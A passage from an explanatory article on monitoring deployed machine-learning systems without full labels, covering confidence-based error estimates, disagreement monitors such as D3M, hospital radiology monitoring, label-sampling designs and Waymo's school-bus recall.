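1. Run the model on labelled validation cases that it never saw in training, and count its errors. Suppose it gets 80 of 1,000 scans wrong, or 8%.
2. Sort these scans by confidence and find the threshold below which exactly 8% of them lie. Suppose this is 0.72.
3. In use, count the unlabelled scans with confidence below 0.72. If 1,300 of 10,000 fall below it, the estimated error rate is 13%.

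The 80 validation scans below the threshold may not be the same scans as the 80 errors. For example, 50 of them might be errors and 30 might be correct answers given with low confidence, while the other 30 errors lie above the threshold. The method gives the right total because the two groups of 30 cancel out, and it will stay accurate only if the two groups remain equal in size.

Confident errors can make the estimate too low. Suppose a new scanner leads the model to misread another 500 of the 10,000 scans, all with 95% confidence. None of them falls below 0.72, so the estimate stays at 13% while the true error rate rises to 18%. If the new images also raised the model's confidence in general, the estimate would fall even as the true error rate rose.

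Garg and colleagues tested the method on artificially corrupted photographs, newly collected versions of standard image sets, unfamiliar subgroups and real changes of setting. Its estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods on these kinds of shift, but the researchers acknowledge that it must fail on some others.

An estimate of the overall error rate also reveals little about missed disease when most errors are false alarms. The cancer-screening tool in the earlier example makes 505 errors on 10,000 scans, and only ten are missed cancers. If the number of missed cancers doubled, the error rate would rise from 5.05% to 5.15%.

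In *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026) describe MOVAL, a tool that corrects confidence scores separately for each class. The correction lets MOVAL estimate measures other than accuracy and reduces the distortion that arises when one class is much rarer than another. They tested it on ordinary photographs and medical images under changes in how the images were acquired.

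If the tool's probabilities were accurate, a hospital could estimate how many cancers the tool had missed by adding up the cancer probabilities of all unflagged scans. But a scan with cancer that the tool confidently scores at 0.1% adds only 0.001 to the total. Class-by-class correction can prevent this only if it still works on the new images. *When Should We Trust Medical Image Models?* (2026) points out that most studies check calibration within a single dataset, so it is unclear how well a correction fitted at one hospital works at another.

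A robotaxi operator could apply the same methods to the objects its cars detect, but the counts would leave out any pedestrian the software missed.

### Disagreement between models

If several models fit the old data equally well but give different answers for a new image, at least one of them is wrong, and it may be the one in use. The Ensembled Monitoring Model applies this idea to one scan at a time, with five separate networks. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, apply it to batches of cases and need only one network. Their algorithm, Disagreement-Driven Deterioration Monitoring (D3M), has three stages:

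1. **Train.** The developers train a network whose last layer produces a range of plausible logits for each class instead of a single value. The average prediction over this range is the model's answer.
2. **Calibrate.** Software draws a random batch of familiar cases that the developers kept out of training. It samples many alternative sets of answers from the last layer, and for each set it calculates the share of cases on which the set differs from the model's own answers. It keeps the largest share, then repeats the process with many other batches. This stage needs no labels.
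3. **Deploy.** Software calculates the largest share in the same way for a batch of new cases. It raises an alarm if the result is higher than, say, 90% of those from the calibration stage.

Suppose the largest disagreement was below 18% in nine out of ten calibration batches of 50 scans. If a new batch of 50 reaches 26%, D3M raises an alarm. Even when nothing has changed, one batch in ten will trigger an alarm, which means about five false alarms a year for a hospital that checks weekly.

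Alternative versions of a single layer tend to give the same answers. D3M therefore draws each answer at random according to its probability, instead of always taking the most likely one, and uses a temperature to spread out the probabilities. If the temperature is too high, D3M can raise an alarm for every batch, harmful or not.

Nguyen and colleagues compared D3M with other monitors on three shifts known to reduce accuracy. The first applied a heart-disease model to patient records from other hospitals. The second replaced CIFAR-10, a standard set of everyday photographs, with newly collected ones. The third applied a network that detects cancer in lymph-node slides to slides from hospitals with different staining and scanning. The table shows how often five of the monitors raised an alarm after 50 new cases.

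| Monitor | Heart-disease records | Everyday photographs | Tissue slides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input test using a trained classifier | 98% | 4% | 59% |
| Input test using maximum mean discrepancy | 27% | 5% | 69% |
| Deep ensemble | 64% | 68% | 82% |
| Detectron (model disagreement) | 82% | 83% | 96% |
| D3M (model disagreement) | 69% | 74% | 99% |

At the allowed false-alarm rate of 10%, the two input tests did no better than chance on the photographs, even though the shift reduced accuracy. The classifier test still did best on the heart-disease records. D3M did about as well as Detectron on the tissue slides and somewhat worse elsewhere. Its results on the heart-disease records varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 33 percentage points. With only ten new cases, D3M detected 89% of the shifts in the tissue slides but no more than 40% in the other two datasets.

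D3M's main advantage over Detectron is that it works without the original training data and without retraining networks while the model is in use. A hospital may not be allowed to keep other patients' scans for monitoring. But D3M depends on a special last layer, so a hospital can't add it to a closed commercial product.

All three shifts were harmful, so the table doesn't show how D3M responds to harmless ones. Nguyen and colleagues tested this with a model that used hospital records to predict which patients would die within 14 days. They trained it on data from before 2018 and checked it on each later half-year. Its accuracy hardly fell, and D3M raised few alarms. They then trained another model on patients aged 18 to 52 and tested it on groups with more and more patients of other ages. Accuracy fell clearly, and every monitor detected the change, though a simple check of patients' ages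 would have found it too.

### What the D3M guarantees cover

Nguyen and colleagues prove their guarantees for an idealised version of D3M that searches through all models with a low error rate on the training distribution. They assume that the question has a yes-or-no answer and that the right answer for each input stays the same. Given enough training data, false alarms stay close to the chosen rate if the shift does not increase disagreement. The monitor also reliably detects a harmful shift if the shift raises the largest possible disagreement and the hospital collects enough new cases. If accuracy falls but the largest disagreement does not rise, the detection rate stays near the false-alarm rate, however many cases the hospital collects. The researchers say this combination is less likely when the original model is accurate.

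More disagreement does not necessarily mean lower accuracy. The paper claims to prove that it does when disagreement rises by at least twice the size of the shift, measured as the largest change in how often any group of inputs occurs. But disagreement can't rise by more than the size of the shift, so no real shift could meet this condition. An alarm from D3M is therefore a reason to obtain labels, since only labels can confirm that accuracy has fallen.

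Confident errors are also a problem for D3M, because all of its alternative predictions come from the same image features. If a white dog's features resemble a white cat's, nearly every version of the last layer will predict "cat".

### What Mayo Clinic tracks

Mayo Clinic relies mostly on simpler signals to monitor its 17 radiology algorithms. Cook and colleagues report that this monitoring began in earnest in spring 2024.

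| Frequency | What the team checks |
|---|---|
| Daily | Technical failures, high memory use and error reports from users |
| Weekly | Run counts, failure rates, image settings and patient demographics |
| Yearly | Causes of failure, user feedback and whether the algorithm still meets a clinical need |

The weekly checks use control charts and some of the input tests described above. Software also sends an alert when a new scanner model appears or when an image setting falls outside the range seen before.

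Run counts showed that two algorithms had stopped working. The brain tractography algorithm stopped because an MRI series had been renamed. An algorithm that outlines the prostate stopped receiving images after changes to the hospital's technical systems. When the team investigated, it learned that another model could do the same job and retired the prostate algorithm. Before the monitoring programme, radiologists often told the team about missing results, which they needed to finish their reports.

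A falling run count is a clear sign of a fault only for algorithms that run often. Tractography averages 29 runs a week, so a week with no runs almost certainly indicates a fault. Two of Mayo's other algorithms average four runs a week, and if patients arrive at random, each will have a week with no runs about once a year by chance.

An algorithm that outlines arteries in the head and neck was failing more and more often, but the cause was harder to find because each case looked different. At the yearly review, the team compared all the failures and found that many came from new photon-counting CT scanners, which can produce very large images with thin slices. The algorithm often ran for more than an hour on one of these images and then stopped without a result, while staff could outline the arteries themselves in less time. The team changed the routing rules to exclude these images and began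 to develop a new model.

In all these cases an algorithm produced no output, and a computer can easily count such failures. Cook and colleagues distinguish these technical failures from cases where an algorithm runs normally but its output is useless, for example because it has marked the wrong region. A person has to detect the useless outputs. Only three of the 17 algorithms yield corrected outlines that the team can compare with the originals to measure accuracy. For the other 14, the team depends largely on users to notice and report mistakes.

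### How other radiologists monitor AI

Few departments seem to do as much as Mayo. *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology* reports interviews with 16 radiologists in Europe and the United States between April and June 2024. Ten were not monitoring AI at all, mostly because their projects were still at an early stage. All 16 had experience with AI or an interest in it, so monitoring was probably rarer in other departments.

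The most common method was to compare the software's past answers with radiology reports by hand, much of it before the software went into regular use. Only one radiologist described using language software to extract the answers from reports. Statistical methods such as input tests were rare. Four participants thought methods without a reference standard could be a useful supplement.

Lack of time was the most common complaint. Some departments let radiologists click a button to agree or disagree with the software, but one participant said that "you often click the errors rather than the normals", so an error rate based on those clicks would be too high. Another participant had received no advice on monitoring from the software's vendor. Several participants also wanted to check for bias between groups of patients, which is difficult when hospitals do not reliably record details such as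 ethnicity.

### FAMOS, a simulated monitoring service

An outside service could do some of this work for hospitals. In *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026) tested one at two NHS trusts with two commercial chest X-ray products. It ran on 898 past X-rays at one site and 564 at the other, so it did not affect patients' care. The images stayed at each hospital, and only summary results went to a shared dashboard. Some of the researchers work for Newton's Tree, whose platform runs the service.

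FAMOS tracks three signals, the simplest of which is unusual images. A network turned each X-ray into a feature vector, and the service flagged X-rays whose vectors were far from the average. It flagged 78 of the 898 X-rays, and most of those 78 had real peculiarities, such as poor positioning or an implant. The researchers set the threshold to flag slightly under 10% of almost any collection of images, so the count itself means little. They also calculated the threshold from the same X-rays they were checking, so this test could find odd images but not a change over time.

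The service also checks whether a product starts to report a finding more or less often than expected. For each finding, the researchers used the patient's age and sex to estimate the chance of a positive answer. A running score, similar to the CUSUM described earlier, then measures the evidence that the odds of a positive answer have doubled. If the expected chance is 10%, a positive answer adds 0.60 to the score and a negative one subtracts 0.10. A separate score measures the evidence that the odds have halved.

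Most findings were stable. One product crossed a limit for three findings and the other for one. These signals may be false alarms, because each score had a 5% chance of raising one and the researchers did not correct for the number of scores. If each product reported 20 findings, there would be 80 scores, which would produce about four false alarms on average even if nothing had changed. A real change would not necessarily mean lower accuracy either, since a product should report more pneumonia when more patients have it.

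The remaining signal is how often readers accept the software's answer. Four readers at each site reviewed 180 X-rays each, in ten sessions over three months. At one site, agreement with the software started at about 72% and did not rise. At the other, it rose from about 70% to about 83% according to the statistical model, although no individual reader's change was large enough to trigger an alarm.

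The readers at the second site were more junior and did the reviews alongside their clinical duties, so they may have started to accept answers without checking them properly. Or they may have learned to tell when the software was right. Luis and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell which, because they had no reference standard. If they had included X-rays they knew the software had got wrong, they could have counted how many of those errors the readers accepted.

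The trial's platform kept its raw monitoring data for only 30 days. The researchers extracted the second site's data too late, so they could report the results for unusual images and changes in the software's answers only for the first site. With the same limit, a hospital that discovered a missed cancer a year after the scan could not check what its monitor had recorded at the time.

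## How to spend a small label budget

A hospital that labels 50 scans a week has 500 labeled scans after ten weeks. Suppose its software read 10,000 scans in that time, 9,000 with high confidence and 1,000 with low confidence. It got 1% of the high-confidence scans and 20% of the low-confidence scans wrong, which makes 290 errors, or an overall error rate of 2.9%. The hospital has to estimate this rate from the 500 scans it labels, so the accuracy of the estimate depends on which scans it chooses.

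### Labels for training and labels for measurement

Active learning means choosing the cases whose labels should improve a model most, which are often those it is unsure about. If the hospital labelled 500 of the 1,000 scans the model was unsure about, it would find about 100 errors, and the developers could retrain the model on them. But the model's error rate on the labelled scans would be 20%, about seven times its true overall rate, and the labels would provide no information about the scans on which it was confident.

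*Active Statistical Inference* (Zrnic and Candès, 2024) also favours labelling uncertain cases, but its sampling rules differ because its aim is to estimate a quantity, not train a model. To measure an error rate from such a sample, the hospital has to know each scan's chance of selection so that it can correct for the overrepresentation of uncertain scans.

Labels used to measure the current version of a model can also help train the next one, but they then can't fairly measure that next version, because models usually do better on cases from their own training data. Once a test has shown a decline, Dolin and colleagues propose that hospitals identify the affected patients and collect labels from that group to recalibrate the model. A hospital would need a fresh sample to check whether the recalibration worked.

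### Stratified sampling

The standard error is the typical distance between an estimate and the true value due to random sampling. With 500 randomly chosen scans, it is 0.75 percentage points, so a 95% confidence interval would run from about 1.4% to 4.4%. Part of this uncertainty comes from the number of unsure scans in the sample, which would average 50 but could easily be 40 or 60.

Stratified sampling removes this variation. The hospital divides the scans into groups, called strata, and labels a fixed number from each. It then weights each group's error rate by the group's share of all scans:

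*overall error rate = 0.9 × confident error rate + 0.1 × unsure error rate*

The best split, known as Neyman allocation, gives each group labels in proportion to its size multiplied by *√(p(1 − p))*, where *p* is its error rate. This product is 0.9 × 0.099 = 0.090 for the confident scans and 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.040 for the unsure ones, so the hospital should label about 346 confident scans and 154 unsure ones. The table compares this split with others, and its last column shows how much one wrong confident answer in the sample adds to the estimated error rate.

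| Confident / unsure labels | Standard error (points) | Random labels needed for the same accuracy | Effect of one confident error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, about 450 / 50 | 0.75 | 500 | 0.20 |
| 450 / 50 | 0.71 | 565 | 0.20 |
| 346 / 154 | 0.58 | 839 | 0.26 |
| 250 / 250 | 0.62 | 732 | 0.36 |
| 155 / 345 | 0.75 | 500 | 0.58 |
| 50 / 450 | 1.28 | 172 | 1.80 |

The split of 155 to 345 is proportional to the expected number of errors in each group, 90 and 200, but it is no better than random sampling. The confident group is so large that even a small mistake about its error rate has a big effect on the total.

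Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026) argue in *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* that the best split is generally infeasible, because estimating how errors vary within each group would itself take many labels. A rough guess is good enough in this example, since any split with 250 to 400 confident labels gives a standard error of at most 0.62 points. The hospital could therefore base its split on the previous period's labels.

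### Importance sampling and the combined design

Importance sampling gives each scan its own chance of selection, usually based on the model's score. It corrects for the unequal chances by giving less weight to scans that were more likely to be drawn. In the example, the best chance for each scan is proportional to the square root of its expected error rate, which makes an unsure scan about 4.5 times as likely to be drawn as a confident one. The hospital would label about 334 confident and 166 unsure scans, with a standard error of 0.59 points. Real scores vary continuously, and importance sampling can use them without a cut-off between "confident" and "unsure". But the number of scans from each group again varies by chance.

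Stratified importance sampling combines the two methods. The hospital fixes the number of labels for each group, then favours likely errors within the group. Marsigli and Lopez de Haro give each group labels in proportion to its size and use this estimator:

*estimated error rate = Σ<sub>j</sub> w<sub>j</sub> × (1/n<sub>j</sub>) × Σ<sub>k</sub> z<sub>k</sub> × p<sub>k</sub> / q<sub>k</sub>*

Here *w<sub>j</sub>* is group *j*'s share of all scans, and *n<sub>j</sub>* is its number of labels. For each labelled scan *k*, *z<sub>k</sub>* is 1 if the software was wrong and 0 if it was right, *q<sub>k</sub>* is the chance of drawing that scan, and *p<sub>k</sub>* is the chance there would be if every scan in the group were equally likely to be drawn.

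The combined design would do worse than importance sampling alone in the two-group example. All scans in a group have the same expected error rate, so the design reduces to the 450/50 split, with a standard error of 0.71 points instead of 0.59. Fixing the number of labels per group removes chance differences between groups, but it can move labels away from the groups with the most errors. Marsigli and Lopez de Haro prove that the combination beats importance sampling only under a condition that reflects this trade-off. The combination is most useful when the groups capture something the scores miss, such as a new scanner, and the scores still pick out likely errors within each group.

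### Adding the machine's predictions

The hospital has labels for only 500 scans, but it has the software's output for all 10,000. Prediction-powered inference uses both. It normally chooses the labelled cases uniformly at random, while the active inference of Zrnic and Candès uses the same estimator with unequal chances:

*estimate = (1/n) × Σ<sub>i</sub> [f<sub>i</sub> + (y<sub>i</sub> − f<sub>i</sub>) × ξ<sub>i</sub> / π<sub>i</sub>]*

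For each of the *n* scans, *f<sub>i</sub>* is the machine's prediction and *y<sub>i</sub>* the true value. In this case *f<sub>i</sub>* is the predicted probability that the software's answer is wrong, and *y<sub>i</sub>* is 1 if it is wrong and 0 if it is right. The chance of labelling the scan is *π<sub>i</sub>*, and *ξ<sub>i</sub>* is 1 if the hospital labels it and 0 otherwise. The calculation has four steps:

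1. Average the predictions. With 1% for 9,000 scans and 20% for 1,000, the average is 2.9%.
2. Label a sample. Each confident scan has a 3.84% chance and each unsure scan a 15.4% chance, which gives about 346 and 154 labels. Suppose the software was wrong on seven of the confident scans and 31 of the unsure ones.
3. Divide each correction by the scan's chance of selection. A wrong confident answer adds (1 − 0.01) / 0.0384, or about 25.8, and a correct one subtracts about 0.26. The confident corrections add up to about 92 and the unsure ones to about 1.
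4. Divide the total of 93 by 10,000 and add the result, 0.93 points, to the average prediction. The estimated error rate is 3.8%.

The estimate is right on average even if the predictions are bad. If the software predicted no errors at all, the first step would give 0% and the corrections would supply the whole estimate. Bad predictions do make the estimate less precise, as the formula for its variance shows:

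*variance = (1/n) × [Var(y) + average of (y − f)² × (1/π − 1)]*

The best sampling probabilities are proportional to the typical size of the prediction error, measured as the square root of the expected *(y − f)²*. In the example, they give a standard error of 0.58 points, compared with 0.71 for uniform probabilities. These figures match those for the best split and the 450/50 split, respectively, because the predictions here only distinguish the two groups that stratified sampling already uses.

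The method can help much more with other quantities. Suppose 30% of the scans show pneumonia and the hospital wants to estimate that share. With 500 random labels alone, the standard error would be 2.0 points. Adding the software's answers, which are right 97.1% of the time, reduces it to 0.87 points, which would otherwise take about 2,760 labels. The method helps more here because the software's answers predict who has pneumonia much better than its confidence scores predict which answers are wrong. A large saving in a study of disease prevalence is therefore weak evidence of what a hospital would save when measuring the software's own errors. Zrnic and Candès report needing over 80% fewer labels than classical methods, but their data came from opinion polls, a census and protein research.

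### A minimum chance for every case

Suppose the hospital spends all 500 labels on unsure scans and assumes that the confident group's error rate is still 1%, as it was in the test before release. The standard error appears to be only 0.18 points. If a new scanner then raises the confident group's error rate to 4%, the overall rate rises from 2.9% to 5.6%, but the estimate stays at about 2.9% because no confident scans were labeled. With the 346/154 split, the hospital would find about 14 errors in the confident group, instead of the three or four expected at a 1% error rate. It would notice a rise this large more than nine times out of ten.

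Every case therefore needs a reasonable chance of being labelled. If the hospital labelled ten confident scans and 490 unsure ones, each labelled confident scan would represent 900. If 1% of confident scans contained errors, about 90% of such samples would include none of those errors, and the estimated overall error rate would be about 2%. Most of the other samples would include one, and the estimate would be about 11%. The standard error would be 2.8 points, almost four times that of random sampling. In the variance formula, a sampling chance of 5% multiplies the squared prediction error by 19, and a chance of 0.1% multiplies it by 999.

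Overconfident software can produce such tiny sampling chances. For yes-or-no questions, Zrnic and Candès set the sampling chance in proportion to the model's reported probability of being wrong. If the software in the example assigned its confident answers a 0.1% chance of error when the true rate was 1%, this rule would select about 22 confident scans and 478 unsure ones, and the standard error would be 1.95 points.

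A simple remedy is to mix the active chances with uniform ones. *Learning U-Statistics with Active Inference* (2026) uses this formula, in which *n<sub>b</sub>* is the label budget and *τ* a weight between 0 and 1:

*π = τ × active chance + (1 − τ) × n<sub>b</sub> / n*

With *τ* = 0.5, every scan in the example has at least a 2.5% chance of being labeled. With the overconfident software, the hospital would then label about 236 confident and 264 unsure scans. The standard error would be 0.64 points, lower than with either the purely active rule or random sampling. The hospital would also have enough labels from the confident group to notice a large rise in that group's errors.

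In *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference*, Li, Zrnic and Candès (2025) use data to choose the mixture. They estimate the size of the model's errors on different kinds of case, calculate the variance for many mixtures and pick the one with the lowest. Because the error estimates may be wrong, they look for the mixture with the lowest variance under the worst plausible mistakes, which moves each case's chance of being labelled closer to uniform.

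The researchers tested this on a survey taken after a US presidential election, using a model trained on too little data to estimate its own uncertainty well. Purely active sampling gave noisier estimates than random sampling, and the mixture did better than both. The researchers prove that, with large samples, the mixture is at least as good as either method alone, provided the monitor can identify the best mixture accurately. A hospital that estimated the error sizes from old labels could still choose badly after a new scanner arrived, so it should give every case a minimum chance of being sampled, whatever the calculation recommends.

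### Results for stratified importance sampling

Marsigli and Lopez de Haro, who work at Amazon, compared sampling designs on six datasets. They measured relative efficiency, the mean squared error of random sampling divided by that of the design. If the value is 2, random sampling needs about twice as many labels to be as accurate as the design. The table shows selected results from five of the datasets.

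| Data | Model's error rate | Labels | Stratified | Importance | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images of handwritten digits (MNIST) | 0.99% | 100 | 0.95 | 7.84 | 8.97 |
| Everyday photographs (CIFAR-10) | 18.83% | 200 | 1.01 | 1.12 | 1.66 |
| Everyday photographs (CIFAR-10) | 18.83% | 750 | 1.21 | 1.62 | 1.59 |
| Measurements of breast cells | 2.46% | 50 | 1.24 | 0.92 | 1.65 |
| Credit-card defaults | 18.88% | 500 | 1.11 | 1.02 | 1.42 |
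| Credit-card defaults | 18.88% | 600 | 0.99 | 1.17 | 0.87 |
| Company's own data | 0.44% | 500 | 2.57 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Company's own data | 0.44% | 2,500 | 2.43 | 4.86 | 4.53 |

The gains were largest on the two datasets with the rarest errors, where a random sample of 100 would contain one error or none. They mostly disappeared for credit-card defaults at larger budgets. With 600 labels, the combined design was slightly worse than random sampling there, though the difference could be due to chance. Importance sampling alone also did best on a sixth dataset, pen-drawn digits, with 80 labels. The paper gives two sets of efficiencies for that test, 3.44 against 2.20 and 1.65 against 1.13, but the order is the same in both.

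Efficiency also depends on how strongly the design favours low-confidence cases. A stronger preference raised the combined design's efficiency on 100 MNIST labels from 8.97 to 14.36. A hospital would have to choose this setting before it had the labels to compare alternatives. Adaptive importance sampling, which updates the selection chances as labels arrive, did better than the combined design on MNIST at the original setting, with an efficiency of 10.31 at 100 labels and 12.82 at 1,400. This method could suit a hospital that labels 50 scans a week, but not one that sends all its scans to a panel at once.

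The researchers drew their labels from ordinary test sets and didn't deliberately shift the distribution of the public data. Low confidence was probably a good sign of error on MNIST, which would explain the large gain. The experiments don't show how well the designs would measure a new kind of error that a model makes with high confidence.

### Results for Active Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference

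A hospital may have several models that can predict the same label, some cheaper to run than others. *Active Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference* (Brawand, Peterson and colleagues, 2026) extends active inference to this situation. For each case, its method (AM-PPI) determines which models to run, how much weight to give each prediction and the probability of labeling the case. A single budget covers both running the models and collecting the labels.

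The experiments compared AM-PPI with two versions of active inference that each used only one model. Two of the tasks involved predicting whether AI-written text agreed with a patient's records. The third used patient data to estimate how common an underactive thyroid was.

| Task | Narrowing of the 90% confidence interval | Where the gain shrinks |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries of laboratory results (MIMIC-III) | About 10% | Budgets at which one model is clearly the better choice |
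| Underactive thyroid | Up to 40% at the lowest budget | About 20% at the largest budget tested |
| Statements about hospital stays (VeriFact-BHC) | About 15% at the lowest budgets | No gain at high budgets |

When label costs dominate, narrowing an interval by 10% through labeling alone would take about 23% more labels, and narrowing it by 40% would take about 2.8 times as many. At other budgets, AM-PPI roughly matched the better of the two baselines, which is useful because a hospital may not know in advance which model to use. Both baselines already used active sampling, so the percentages do not measure the gain over labeling randomly chosen examples.

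The thyroid result comes from a sample that the researchers balanced to include equal numbers of healthy and ill patients. The gain could be different in a real screening programme, where most people are healthy.

AM-PPI also needs labelled cases before it can start, which Brawand and colleagues do not count in the budget. For the statements about hospital stays, they used a quarter of a dataset of 13,070, or roughly 3,300 labelled statements, to calibrate the method, then tested budgets of 50 to 500 labels. A hospital that produced 50 labels a week would need more than a year to collect the calibration set. It might do better to use those labels to measure the error rate directly, unless it already had them from earlier work.

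The researchers used a minimum sampling chance of 1% to keep the calculation stable. They warn that distribution shift can make the stored uncertainty estimates wrong. Badly calibrated estimates can lead to too few labels from some patient groups and hide a decline in those groups, so the researchers recommend checking the estimates separately for each group. AM-PPI may save little in radiology if running another model costs almost nothing compared with a radiologist's time, because a hospital could then run every model on every scan.

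### From test datasets to scans and roads

Neither 2026 comparison used medical scans or driving data. Marsigli and Lopez de Haro's only images were handwritten digits and small everyday photographs, and their breast-cancer dataset contains numerical measurements of cell nuclei. All of AM-PPI's healthcare tasks used text or tables. The formulas apply to any kind of data, but the savings depend on how well a model's uncertainty predicts its errors. A hospital or carmaker would have to measure that for its own system.

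Even with a good sampling design, 500 labels may be too few to estimate the number of missed cancers. In the earlier screening example, the 9,415 unflagged scans included ten cancers. Suppose eight of them were among the highest-scoring tenth of those scans. If the hospital labelled 500 unflagged scans at random, its estimate of the number of missed cancers would have a standard error of about 14. Dividing the 500 labels in the best way between the highest-scoring tenth and the rest would reduce the standard error to about 10, which is as large as the number of missed cancers.

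A pedestrian the detector misses has no confidence score, so carmakers have to sample whole frames for labeling instead of detected objects. They also have to give frames with no detections a minimum chance of selection.

The standard errors above also assume independent cases, but frames from the same drive share weather, roads and often the same errors. If a carmaker labels 50 frames from each of ten drives and errors within a drive have a correlation of 0.1, its 500 labels are only about as informative as 85 independent ones. It would learn much more by labelling one frame from each of 500 drives.

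## How monitoring supports a claim that a system is safe

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It divides this claim into smaller ones that can be tested. For example, a robotaxi company might claim that its cars stay stopped for school buses that are loading children, and support the claim with simulations and closed-course drives. The company gathers this evidence before release, so the claim also depends on assumptions, for example that later software updates will not change how the cars behave around buses.

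Testing before release covers conditions that the developers thought of. Incident reporting records events that someone noticed and passed on, but usually not how often the system handled the same situation correctly. Live supervision checks one decision at a time, as when a radiologist reads a deferred scan. Post-deployment monitoring measures many decisions over time, including those of the human supervisors. A radiologist who corrects a missed bleed protects that patient, but the hospital will notice that the software has got worse only if someone counts the corrections.

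Monitoring has three jobs in a safety case:

1. **Checking assumptions.** Some assumptions need no labels to check, such as that every scan comes from a scanner on which the hospital tested the software.
2. **Detecting change.** This requires a baseline and a decision about how large a decline is tolerable.
3. **Verifying a fix.** The developer has to compare error rates before and after the fix. If the fix works, errors become rare, so it can take a long time to show that they have nearly stopped.

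### A monitoring plan for one imaging tool

Suppose a hospital uses software to clear head scans without a radiologist, as in the earlier example, and claims that fewer than 0.5% of the cleared scans show a bleed. A test before release found a rate of 0.2%. The table shows how the hospital could monitor two assumptions behind its claim.

| | Familiar scans | Few missed bleeds |
|---|---|---|
| Assumption | Scans come from scanners and protocols used in the test | About 0.2% of cleared scans still show a bleed |
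| Indicator | Scanner model and settings recorded in the image file | Bleeds found when radiologists re-read randomly chosen cleared scans |
| Alarm threshold | One scan from an untested scanner or protocol | Four bleeds in 600 scans |
| Labels required | None | 50 a week for 12 weeks |
| Action on alarm | A radiologist reads all such scans until the hospital has tested the software on them | A radiologist reads every scan until the hospital finds and corrects the cause |

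If the miss rate is still 0.2%, the re-readings will trigger a false alarm in about 3% of 12-week periods. If the rate has risen to 1%, they will trigger an alarm in about 85% of periods. If it has risen to 0.6%, which is above the claimed limit, they will trigger an alarm in only about half.

Twelve weeks without an alarm therefore do not prove that the rate is below 0.5%. If the true rate is 0.2%, the hospital needs about 2,400 re-readings for an 80% chance of showing this with 95% confidence, which takes almost a year at 50 a week. It's better to collect this evidence while radiologists are still reading every scan, before the software clears any alone.

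Dolin and colleagues write that the tolerable decline should reflect what matters clinically. The hospital should set the threshold and the action in advance, or staff may dismiss the fourth bleed as an exception. It should also mix the re-readings into ordinary work so that radiologists do not know which scans the software has cleared.

Awais and Rehman (2026) suggest a cheaper approach in *From plug-and-play to institution-calibrated radiology AI*. Since nobody can review every case, they recommend sampling cases where the radiologist disagreed with the software, known misses, and alerts with serious consequences. This is a good way to find faults, but it can't be used to calculate the miss rate in this example because no radiologist has read the cleared scans.

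Awais and Rehman also propose that each hospital keep a performance profile of its AI tools, broken down by scanner, protocol and patient group. They compare it to an antibiogram, a hospital's record of which antibiotics work against its local bacteria. The profile would show which results the hospital needs to recheck when it replaces a scanner or changes a protocol.

### Waymo and stopped school buses

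In autumn 2025, Waymo's robotaxis repeatedly drove past stopped school buses that had their red lights flashing and stop arms out. Waymo described the fault in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its software already had a feature meant to keep cars from holding up priority vehicles, including school buses. After a release dated 20 August changed how the software predicted what other road users would do, it could calculate that a car waiting for a school bus was in the way, and the car would drive on. The cars had slowed or stopped for the buses first, so more accurate confidence scores for detecting buses would probably not have prevented this fault.

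Most of the fleet received the release in mid-September. On 22 September, Waymo's field monitoring detected a car that slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then drove on before the bus had retracted its stop arm. Engineers found the cause in October while investigating a rise in such events. On 30 October, Waymo's Field Safety Committee decided to issue a fix outside the normal release schedule, and Waymo installed it between 5 and 17 November. On 10 December, Waymo filed a recall for 3,067 vehicles, all of which already had the fix. By then it knew of 12 citations related to the fault, but no collisions.

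So Waymo's monitoring detected the change within weeks. It was harder to tell whether the fix had worked, and some of the best evidence came from outside the company. The Austin Independent School District in Texas installed cameras on all 519 of its buses in 2024, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. The district counted 19 violations by Waymo cars since the start of the school year in its letter of 20 November, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025). Five came after Waymo wrote on 5 November that updates were in place to resolve the issue. In one, a car passed the bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. Some of the five cars may not have had the fix yet, because Waymo didn't finish installing it until 17 November.

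In early December, the district provided seven buses and a parking lot for a four-hour test with two Waymo cars. School Transportation News reports that two or three more violations followed, and by mid-January the district's total was 24.

### The violation on 12 January

One of the violations after the fix had a different cause. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account, describes an empty Waymo that approached a school bus from the opposite direction in Austin on the morning of 12 January. The Waymo was the first vehicle to stop. It then sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant, in Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles passed the bus, four of them before the Waymo moved. There was no crash.

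The car had deferred to a person, as a system should when it is uncertain, and the person gave the wrong answer. The November fix was meant to address a different cause, cars driving on to avoid holding up a bus, so it could not have prevented this error. The fix could have worked as intended and the claim that the cars stay stopped for school buses would still have been false. A company therefore needs to check both whether a fix has removed the known cause and whether the original claim is now true.

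Waymo could monitor its remote assistants by comparing a random sample of their answers with footage from the bus cameras. This would show how often the assistants correct an error and how often they introduce one.

### The recall query and Waymo's response

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query on 2,895 Waymo vehicles to investigate whether their recall remedy was adequate. The agency found that most of the incidents it had identified came after the company completed the fix, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. It will also investigate what caused the later incidents. The query is not a finding that the fix failed, as Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) points out, and NHTSA has kept the total number of incidents confidential.

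The share of incidents that happened after the fix is a weak measure of whether it worked, because the period after the fix was much longer than the period before. The cars drove with the fault for about nine weeks before Waymo completed the fix, and NHTSA opened the query almost a year after that. If NHTSA counted incidents over that whole year, most of them could have happened after the fix even if it halved the weekly rate.

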